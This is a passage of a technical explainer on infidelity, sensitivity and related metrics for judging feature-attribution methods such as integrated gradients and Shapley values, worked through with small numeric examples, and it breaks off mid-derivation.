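# Infidelity and sensitivity: two measures for evaluating feature attributions

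## What a feature attribution is and why it is hard to judge

Feature attributions are a common way to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Each attribution explains a single prediction and is a vector of importance scores, one for each input of the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed two numerical measures of an attribution's quality, infidelity and sensitivity. An attribution has low infidelity if its scores correctly predict how the model's output responds to substantial changes in the input, and low sensitivity if the scores themselves barely change when the input changes by a tiny amount.

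Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its input features are the pixels, and an attribution for one photograph labelled "dog" gives each pixel a score, which is positive if the pixel raised the output for "dog" and negative if it lowered it. The scores can be shown as an image, called a saliency map, in which each pixel's colour represents its score. A developer may study the map to find out whether the network relies on the animal or on something incidental, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of dogs.

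A loan model has fewer features. It might take income, existing debt and length of credit history as inputs and estimate the probability of default. US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure for finding these reasons that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It groups related features into factors (several measures of credit history may become one), compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and divides the difference between the two scores among the factors. The lender then lists the factors with the largest shares in the rejection notice. If the shares are wrong, the applicant is given a false reason and may spend a year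 trying to fix the wrong problem.

### The main attribution methods

The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. This rate can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a network with a single input $x$ whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that the feature does not matter, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

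To speak of a prediction "without" a feature one needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For picture classifiers a black image is a common choice; Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list others, among them the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, takes the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies each entry of the average by the distance between that feature's baseline value and its actual value:

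$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the levelled-off network, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise of the output. Integrated gradients attributions always sum to the change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

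Two other methods modify the gradient to clean up the noisy maps it tends to produce. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes an attribution for each noisy copy and averages the results. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient signal travels backwards through the network. At each ReLU (a unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones), it sets the signal to zero if the signal is negative or the unit had a negative input. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods, that dropping the negative contributions may make the map easier to look at.

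The remaining methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with its baseline value and takes the drop in output as the score. The resulting map depends a good deal on the size of the patch. In an example from *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject of the picture. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

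Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. To compute them, we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, record how much each switch changes the output, and average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The values satisfy completeness, but for an image of 100 by 100 pixels there are 10,000 factorial orders, so SHAP methods mostly rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

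### A worked example

The product of two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, is a model small enough to work through by hand. Its output is 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the one with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient at $(2, 3)$ is $(3, 2)$. For integrated gradients, the points on the line from the baseline are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. Its average as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 is $(1.5, 1)$. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives $(3, 3)$, whose entries sum to 6, as completeness requires.

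The pairs $(1.5, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$ carry the same information in different units. Yeh and colleagues call the first a local form. Each of its scores is an output change per unit of input change, so to find the effect of a particular input change, one multiplies the score by the size of that change. The second pair is the global form, in which the scores have already been multiplied by the input minus the baseline. The gradient is in local form, and its global form is $(6, 6)$.

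| Method | Local form | Global form | Sum of global form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | 12 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 |

The distinction between local and global attributions goes back to Ancona and colleagues, who illustrate it with two investments. The capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The investments can correctly be ranked either way. The second ranks higher in a local attribution, because another dollar there returns \$10 rather than \$1.05, while the first ranks higher in a global attribution, because it contributed \$105,000 of the final capital against \$10,000 from the second. Ancona and colleagues count integrated gradients among the global methods.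 Dividing its scores by each feature's distance from the baseline puts them into local units, but they still average over the whole path from the baseline and do not describe the immediate surroundings of the input.

Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 increases the product by 0.3, which is exactly what the gradient implies ($3 \times 0.1$) and twice what integrated gradients implies. Setting both features to zero lowers the product by 6, as integrated gradients implies, whereas the gradient implies a drop of 12. Setting only $x_1$ to zero also lowers the product by 6, and here the gradient is right. No pair of scores is right in every case, because setting either feature to zero lowers the product by 6, so scores that add up would imply a drop of 12 when both are set to zero. Ancona and colleagues explain more generally that one number per feature cannot adequately represent interactions between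 features. The methods they compare all agree, and are all exact, only where the model behaves linearly.

### No answer key

We can check a classifier's predictions against the true labels, but attributions have no such labels. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a 2026 paper on drawing saliency maps, makes this point for images. People can draw a box around the object in a picture, but the evidence the model used may lie outside the box. A saliency map that stays inside the box can therefore be wrong about a model that relies on the background.

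Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients, applied to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, gave high scores to pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The method might be at fault, or the scores might be correct because the network had learned to associate such butterflies with leaves. Deleting the high-scoring pixels and watching the output does not show which explanation is right, because a picture with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data, the model and the attribution method.

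Their solution was to lay down axioms, such as completeness, and look for methods that satisfy them. Axioms rule out some methods but can still leave several to choose from. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the feature that sets the minimum, while Shapley values assign one half to each feature. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Methods often disagree on realistic models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a correlation of 1 would mean the same ordering of the features).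 Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path or the way of altering the input, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that asking people to judge explanations when there is no answer key measures the wrong thing. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is easier to test because behaviour is observable. People are poor judges of faithfulness on either definition. Someone who needs the explanation does not already understand the model, so they can only compare the explanation with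 what they think the model ought to do.

Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model made its predictions. In a courtroom, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

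Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the appearance of an attribution map can mislead. They took trained image networks, replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. The gradient's map changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation's map hardly changed, even when nothing the network had learned was left. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original ones. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily have taken them for explanations of a working network.

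In a more recent experiment related to the watermark example, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark. Their accuracy score (area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the animal. A map that revealed this shortcut should look different for the other networks. But under all three conditions, all five methods tested gave pixels in the watermarked area, on average, about twice the importance of the average pixel. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained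 no more than 3% of the variation.

So a developer who sees a bright watermark on a map cannot infer that the network learned to use it as a clue. But even networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures (0.85 on the first test set, against 0.90 on clean ones), so the mark did affect their outputs, and a map that gives it a high score may be partly faithful to their behaviour. Checking this requires comparing the scores with the changes in output, which is what infidelity does.

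The first version of Yeh and colleagues' paper, a preprint of January 2019, proposed sensitivity as its only new measure, with bounds on the sensitivity of existing methods and ways of lowering it. To test whether steadier attributions were also more faithful, they adapted an existing measure, the correlation between the scores of a set of altered pixels and the resulting change in output. They added infidelity in the version for the December 2019 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The reviewers had wanted more evidence, and according to the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2019), Yeh and colleagues' response, which concerned adding a sanity check among other things, increased the reviewers' confidence in the paper.

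## The families of metrics for evaluating attributions

Researchers already had several ways of scoring an attribution when Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity. Most of these metrics alter the input, run the model again and compare the new output with the old. They differ in which features they alter and which changes in output count in the attribution's favour. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight of them into three groups. Correspondence metrics measure how well the scores predict the changes in output. Dependence metrics measure how much the output changes when the top-scoring features are altered. The third group, retained support and invariance, measures whether the top features alone keep the output high, or whether the output stays the same when only the other features change.

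The metrics can be divided into three groups because a vector of scores can be read in three ways. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, it can be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few that matter.

The product example has too few features to show the differences, so we add a third one. The new model is $g(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1x_2 + 4x_3$, explained at $(2, 3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. Its output is 10. In global form, occlusion (like the gradient) gives the scores $(6, 6, 4)$, while Shapley values (like integrated gradients) give $(3, 3, 4)$. Occlusion therefore ranks the third feature last and Shapley values rank it first. To compute the metrics we need the output for every combination of features kept at their actual values, with the rest set to zero:

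| Features kept | All | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 only | 1 only | 2 only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Disturbing the top features

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, destroyed a picture piece by piece. They ranked its regions by their scores, replaced the pixels of the top region (a square of 9 by 9) with random values, then did the same to the next region, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early. They summarised the fall by the area over the perturbation curve, where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of steps:

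$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

They averaged this over all pictures in a dataset. The deletion metric in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the area under the same kind of curve, so a low value is good. It sets removed pixels to a constant instead of random values.

In the three-feature model, occlusion's ranking removes the first feature, then the second, then the third, and the outputs are 10, 4, 4 and 0. The Shapley ranking removes the third feature first, and the outputs are 10, 6, 0 and 0. If we take the average of the four outputs as the area, the deletion score is 4.5 for occlusion and 4 for Shapley values, so Shapley values do better. The first removal lowers the output more under occlusion's ranking, by 6 against 4, but the second doesn't change it because the product is already zero.

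Comprehensiveness removes the top features all at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced it for models that classify text, where the explanation is a set of words or passages called a rationale. If $x \setminus R$ is the text with the rationale $R$ deleted, and $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R)$$

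and a high value is good. A vector of scores has to be turned into a rationale first, usually by taking the $k$ highest-scoring words. The choice of $k$ can decide the result. Removing one feature from our model gives a comprehensiveness of 6 for occlusion and 4 for Shapley values, but removing two gives 6 and 10. (These are outputs, not probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by averaging over several lengths, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

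All of these metrics give credit only when the output falls. Shanklin and colleagues also list the prediction gap on important features, which uses the absolute size of the change, so a feature that had been lowering the output counts as much as one that had been raising it.

### Keeping only the top features

Sufficiency is the counterpart of comprehensiveness. It deletes everything except the rationale and measures how much of the output is lost:

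$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

Despite the name, a low value is good. If we keep two features of the three-feature model, occlusion keeps the first and second and scores $10 - 6 = 4$. Shapley values keep the third and one of the other two, and score $10 - 4 = 6$. Occlusion does better here, although it did worse on comprehensiveness with the same two features. This happens because the first two features are useful only as a pair. Removing one of them along with the third feature reduces the output to zero, which is good for comprehensiveness, but keeping only one of them adds nothing to the third feature's 4.

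DeYoung and colleagues computed both metrics on seven text datasets. On film reviews, LIME's scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights, which a network learns to place on each word as it reads, and 0.058 for random scores. But attention weights agreed better than LIME's scores with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where higher is better). Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

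The random scores are included because the raw values depend on both the model and the attribution. On reports of medical trials, for instance, the sufficiency of gradient scores was −0.138, which means the classifier was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole article.

The insertion metric, also from Petsiuk and colleagues, tests sufficiency step by step. It starts from a picture without detail, restores the pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and takes the area under the curve of outputs, so higher is better. In the three-feature model, the outputs are 0, 0, 6 and 10 for occlusion (an average of 4) and 0, 4, 4 and 10 for Shapley values (an average of 4.5).

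For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the picture rather than a blank one. Blurring avoids the sharp edges that might make an oval patch of restored pixels look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained.

Restoring pixels from the top of the ranking produces the same images as deleting them from the bottom, in reverse order, if both use the same filling. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note this equivalence in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define their deletion curve in the bottom-up order, so with a shared filling, the area under either the insertion or the deletion curve determines the other. In practice the fillings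 differ, so researchers report both.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for preferring deletion. Deletion starts from the original image, so it tests the model near the input being explained, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from that input. The paper also observes that sharply concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Its own attribution method does best on deletion, so the preference favors that method, but the argument about starting points applies to any method.

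Møller and colleagues use the insertion curve as a training objective. They train a second network to produce attributions for a fixed model, and reward it for rankings with a large area under the curve. The resulting attributions also did well on other metrics. Still, a good insertion score is weaker evidence for a method that was trained to get one.

They also give a condition under which a single ranking can be the best at every number of features. The best set of $n$ features must always lie inside the best set of $n + 1$. Our small model violates this condition, because the best single feature to keep is the third, but the best pair is the first and second.

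### Predicting the size of the change

The metrics so far use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 or replacing the scores with ranks would not change the results. Correspondence metrics use the scores' actual values.

Ancona and colleagues developed their metric, sensitivity-n, after two attribution methods disagreed about an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in order of score, following occlusion's ranking had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following integrated gradients' ranking had the larger effect. They suspected that occlusion describes features well in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures many features acting together. To test this, they needed a metric that let them vary the number of features.

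An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all of them are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[S=0]})$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the global-form score of feature $i$, and $x_{[S=0]}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies the condition for $n = 1$ by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, the condition is completeness. No method they studied satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how closely each method satisfies it. For a given $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation, which is 1 when the two sides have an exact increasing linear relationship.

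The three-feature model shows how much can depend on $n$:

| Features removed | Drop in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The correlation is 1 for occlusion and −1 for Shapley values when $n = 1$, and the reverse when $n = 2$. An example this small can only produce these extremes, because each column contains just two different values for a given $n$. On real networks, Ancona and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in all their experiments, and they recommend integrated gradients or similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features.

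Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is nearly the same metric. It fixes one size for the sets and allows any baseline in place of zero:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S = \text{baseline}]})\right)$$

Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate. The problem grows with the number of features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and 100 random sets cover very few of the possible combinations. Gevaert and colleagues therefore propose a variant for images that divides each image into segments and removes whole segments.

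Correlation also does not reflect some errors, because it stays the same if every score is doubled or if the same constant is added to every score, which shifts all the sums for sets of one size equally. In the table, Shapley values have a perfect correlation for $n = 2$, even though two of their three predictions are too low by 3. Infidelity averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so these errors increase it. Over the same three sets, it is $(0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6$ for Shapley values and $(36 + 0 + 0)/3 = 12$ for occlusion.

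### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe all eight of their metrics in terms of comparisons, an assessment and an aggregation. The comparisons are altered inputs that the metric compares with the original. The assessment is a rule that evaluates the attribution for each comparison, using the model's outputs on the two inputs. The aggregation combines these evaluations into one number. Shanklin and colleagues reverse the sign of metrics such as infidelity so that higher is always better.

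| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the top features | Drop in output | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Input after each removal | Drop in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Top features alone | Drop in output, sign reversed | Only one comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of $n$ features moved to the baseline | Drop in output, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
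| Infidelity | Changes drawn from the perturbation distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, sign reversed | Mean |

For infidelity, each comparison draws an input change $I$ from the perturbation distribution and sets the altered input $x - I$ beside the original $x$. With an attribution $\phi$ in local form, the predicted change in output is the sum of each score times the change in its feature, written $\phi^\top I$. The assessment is then

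$$-\left(f(x) - f(x - I) - \phi^\top I\right)^2$$

and the aggregation is the average over all the changes drawn.

The table also shows where each metric uses the attribution. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and sufficiency use it to determine which altered inputs the model sees, then calculate the result the same way for every attribution. For infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the altered inputs are chosen independently of the attribution, whose scores are used only to compare the predicted change in the model's output with the actual change. These two metrics can therefore evaluate any number of attributions for the same input using one batch of model outputs.

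### Metrics outside the three groups

The three-part description covers metrics that evaluate an attribution using a fixed model's outputs. It does not cover retraining-based evaluation, which trains a new model on altered data, or several other kinds of test.

Stability metrics compare attributions with one another, so an attribution could be perfectly stable and still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity measures the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a small radius. Bhatt and colleagues restrict the comparison to actual data points within the radius that receive the same prediction. They also define an average version, which depends less on any single neighbour.

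Complexity metrics measure how simple an attribution is, since simpler maps are easier to read. They are computed from the attribution alone, so they don't measure how well it describes the model. Bhatt and colleagues divide each score's absolute value by the total and compute the entropy of the resulting shares, which is zero if one feature has all the importance and highest if all features have equal shares. Alongside their curves, Samek and colleagues used a cruder measure, the file size of the compressed saliency map.

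The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues checks whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised. Gevaert and colleagues treat it as a pass-or-fail check because it does not grade the methods that pass. Even a pass-or-fail check needs a way to decide whether two maps are alike. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks...* (2018), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that how they computed rank correlations and compared maps visually made integrated gradients look less responsive to the weights than it was. The reply claims only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

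The last family of metrics uses test cases where the right answer is known. In a test described by Gevaert and colleagues, Yang and Kim pasted objects from one collection of photographs into scenes from another and trained a network to recognise either the object or the scene. Because they knew where each object was, they knew at least which pixels should matter more for one task than for the other. Impact coverage, another metric in Gevaert and colleagues' comparison, adds a patch designed to change the classifier's prediction and measures how much the patch overlaps the pixels with the highest attribution scores.

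These tests come closest to supplying the correct answers that ordinary attributions lack, but they apply only to specially prepared data. They also assume that the model uses the evidence the experimenter planted, and a network may have learned something else. Finally, the correct answers must measure the same quantity as the attributions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested methods on a synthetic regression, where each feature's contribution to a prediction was known. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes rather than contributions, so they gave each of the three features with linear effects a score close to one, whatever it had contributed. The paper concludes that they are unsuitable for measuring individual contributions.

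### What each metric needs

Gevaert and colleagues also classify metrics by what the evaluator must have. Type I metrics need the model and a finished attribution. They include deletion, insertion, sensitivity-n, infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation. An auditor who has a company's saliency map and can run the model can compute any of these metrics without knowing how the company made the map.

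Type II metrics must rerun the attribution method. Max-sensitivity needs a new attribution for every nearby input, and impact coverage needs one for the patched image. The randomisation test, which Gevaert and colleagues leave out of their comparison, also needs new attributions for the randomised networks.

Rerunning the method can take a lot of computation. Gevaert and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 nearby inputs. Integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per attribution, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, so 50 new attributions take between 1,000 and 15,000. Gevaert and colleagues estimate infidelity from 1,000 samples, which takes about 1,000 runs of the model, whichever method produced the attribution.

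### The many meanings of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" has at least five meanings in this literature, and a high value is good under some of them and bad under others.

| Term | What it refers to | What is desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | Agreement between the scores of $n$ features and the effect of removing them | Equality, or a correlation near 1 |
| Sensitivity axiom | A nonzero score for a feature that alone changes the output | The axiom holds |
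| Max-sensitivity | Change in the attribution when the input barely moves | A value near 0 |
| Sensitivity to parameters | Change in the attribution when the model's weights become random | A clear change |
| Sensitivity of the output | Rate at which the output changes with a feature | Neither high nor low, as it describes the model |

The axiom comes from Sundararajan and colleagues and has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. A feature the model does not depend on must have a score of zero. Completeness guarantees the first part, because when only one feature changes, its score must equal the whole difference in output.

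The levelled-off network from the previous section shows how three of these meanings differ. Its gradient is 0 at $x = 2$ and at every nearby point, so the gradient's max-sensitivity for a small radius is 0, the best possible value. But the gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, because the network's output at $x = 2$ differs from its output at the baseline, and it fails sensitivity-n with $n = 1$ for the same reason.

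The last meaning in the table is the oldest everyday one, and some authors contrast it with attribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, illustrates the contrast with the function $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$. At $(0, 0)$ the slope is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine term, which depends only on the second feature. In this usage a gradient measures sensitivity and is not an attribution, whereas Yeh and colleagues count it as a local form of attribution.

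A single paper sometimes mixes different meanings of "sensitivity". *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) introduces sensitivity-n as the extension of "sensitivity" to sets of several features. It then cites Yeh and colleagues on the relationship between sensitivity and infidelity, including their result that smoothing can lower sensitivity. That result concerns max-sensitivity, where a lower value means a more stable attribution. A reader could easily conclude instead that smoothing lowers sensitivity-n, which would be a loss of faithfulness.

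## How infidelity is defined and what the choice of perturbation does

Infidelity is the average squared error when we use an attribution to predict how the model's output responds to changes in the input. Yeh and colleagues define it for one model $f$, one input $x$ and one attribution $\phi$ in local form. The evaluator must also choose the perturbation distribution $\mu_I$ that generates these changes, and this choice can determine which of two attributions scores better.

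### The definition step by step

Each draw from the perturbation distribution is a vector $I$ with one entry per feature. The altered input is $x - I$, so a positive entry lowers its feature. Infidelity compares the drop in output that the attribution predicts, $\phi^\top I$, with the actual drop, and averages the squared gap over the whole distribution:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

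In the product example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, drawing the perturbation $I = (2, 0)$ sets the first feature to zero, and the output falls from 6 to 0. Integrated gradients, whose local form is $(1.5, 1)$, predicts a drop of $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, so the gap is $-3$ and its square is 9. The gradient, $(3, 2)$, predicts a drop of 6, so its error on this draw is zero.

Subtracting $I$ instead of adding it is convenient for baselines because, if $I$ is the input minus the baseline, then $x - I$ is the baseline. Yeh and colleagues call the perturbations "significant" to distinguish them from the tiny input changes that max-sensitivity uses, but the formula sets no minimum size.

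### Completeness and sensitivity-n as special cases

If the distribution contains only the change $I = x - x'$, where $x'$ is the baseline, infidelity is zero exactly when the global-form scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness.

This is a weak test of the individual scores because it is a single equation, however many features there are. In the product example, any pair of scores with $2\phi_1 + 3\phi_2 = 6$ passes. The integrated gradients scores pass, but so do $(3, 0)$, which gives all the credit to the first feature, and $(0, 2)$, which gives it all to the second.

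Sensitivity-n requires one equation to hold for each set $S$ of $n$ features. Let the perturbation $I$ equal $x_i - x'_i$ for the features in $S$ and zero for the others. If we draw $S$ at random from all sets of size $n$, infidelity is zero exactly when the attribution satisfies sensitivity-n for the baseline $x'$.

Yeh and colleagues used mean squared error instead of Ancona and colleagues' correlation, partly because correlation is harder to optimise. The squared error is a quadratic function of the scores, so setting its derivatives to zero gives linear equations for the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so it cannot determine a single best attribution.

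Correlation also requires the output change to vary from one perturbation to the next. In the product example, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 6, so the correlation is undefined, but infidelity can still be computed.

### Which changes to draw

Yeh and colleagues wanted a measure that allows perturbations besides setting features to zero or to one fixed baseline. They list several perturbation distributions, and each tests something different.

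With **one baseline**, infidelity measures how far the scores are from satisfying completeness. For the loan model, low infidelity would mean that the scores together account for the difference between the applicant's result and the approved reference profile's.

One choice of perturbation moves a randomly drawn subset of the features to the baseline and leaves the rest unchanged. Low infidelity then means that the scores predict how the model's output changes when features are removed separately and in groups. The evaluator must also decide how often to draw subsets of each size.

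A noisy baseline moves the input to $x' + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero. Yeh and colleagues object that a fixed baseline leaves out noise in the input and in the baseline. With noise, the scores have to account for the difference between the picture and many nearly black pictures, not just an exactly black one. This separates attributions that tie under a fixed baseline. If the noise in the product example has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature, infidelity is about 0.033 for integrated gradients, 0.040 for $(0, 2)$ and 0.090 for $(3, 0)$.

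When the baseline is random, it can take quite different values, such as the profiles of several approved applicants. One set of scores must then explain the applicant's difference from all of them. This is harder if the model is nonlinear, because a feature's effect may depend on which applicant we compare with.

For images, each draw removes a square of pixels at a random position. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels is not very meaningful, since the pixels around each gap still carry nearly the same information. A large image also has too many subsets of pixels to cover them all. Removing a square takes out a whole piece of the picture, and the scores must predict the effect of losing it.

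Yeh and colleagues also varied the size of the squares by dataset. They used squares from 1 by 1 to 10 by 10 pixels for the handwritten digits of MNIST, up to 15 by 15 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The largest square covers about 13% of an MNIST image and 22% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but less than 2% of an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224. The ImageNet test therefore concerns the loss of relatively small details.

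An evaluator with a specific question can design the perturbations around it. In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues used pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other, and wanted to know which half the model relied on. They used the left half and the right half as the perturbations.

Their list of perturbations does not include random noise centred on the input, although the definition allows it and later papers use it. Such noise tests something different from the noisy baseline, which moves the input all the way to the neighbourhood of the baseline. If the noise is small, the input hardly moves, and the scores need only describe the model's slope nearby. Sarpong and Commey draw a similar contrast between Gaussian perturbations, which test the response to noise, and sparse ones, which test the removal of features.

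### The same attributions in the opposite order

The product example shows how much this matters. Suppose first that we remove $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, each with probability one third.

| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by gradient | Squared gap | Drop predicted by integrated gradients | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 0 |
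| Average | | | **12** | | **6** |

Integrated gradients has half the infidelity of the gradient. Now suppose instead that we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. If the two entries of $I$ are $a$ and $b$, the actual drop is

$$6 - (2 - a)(3 - b) = 3a + 2b - ab$$

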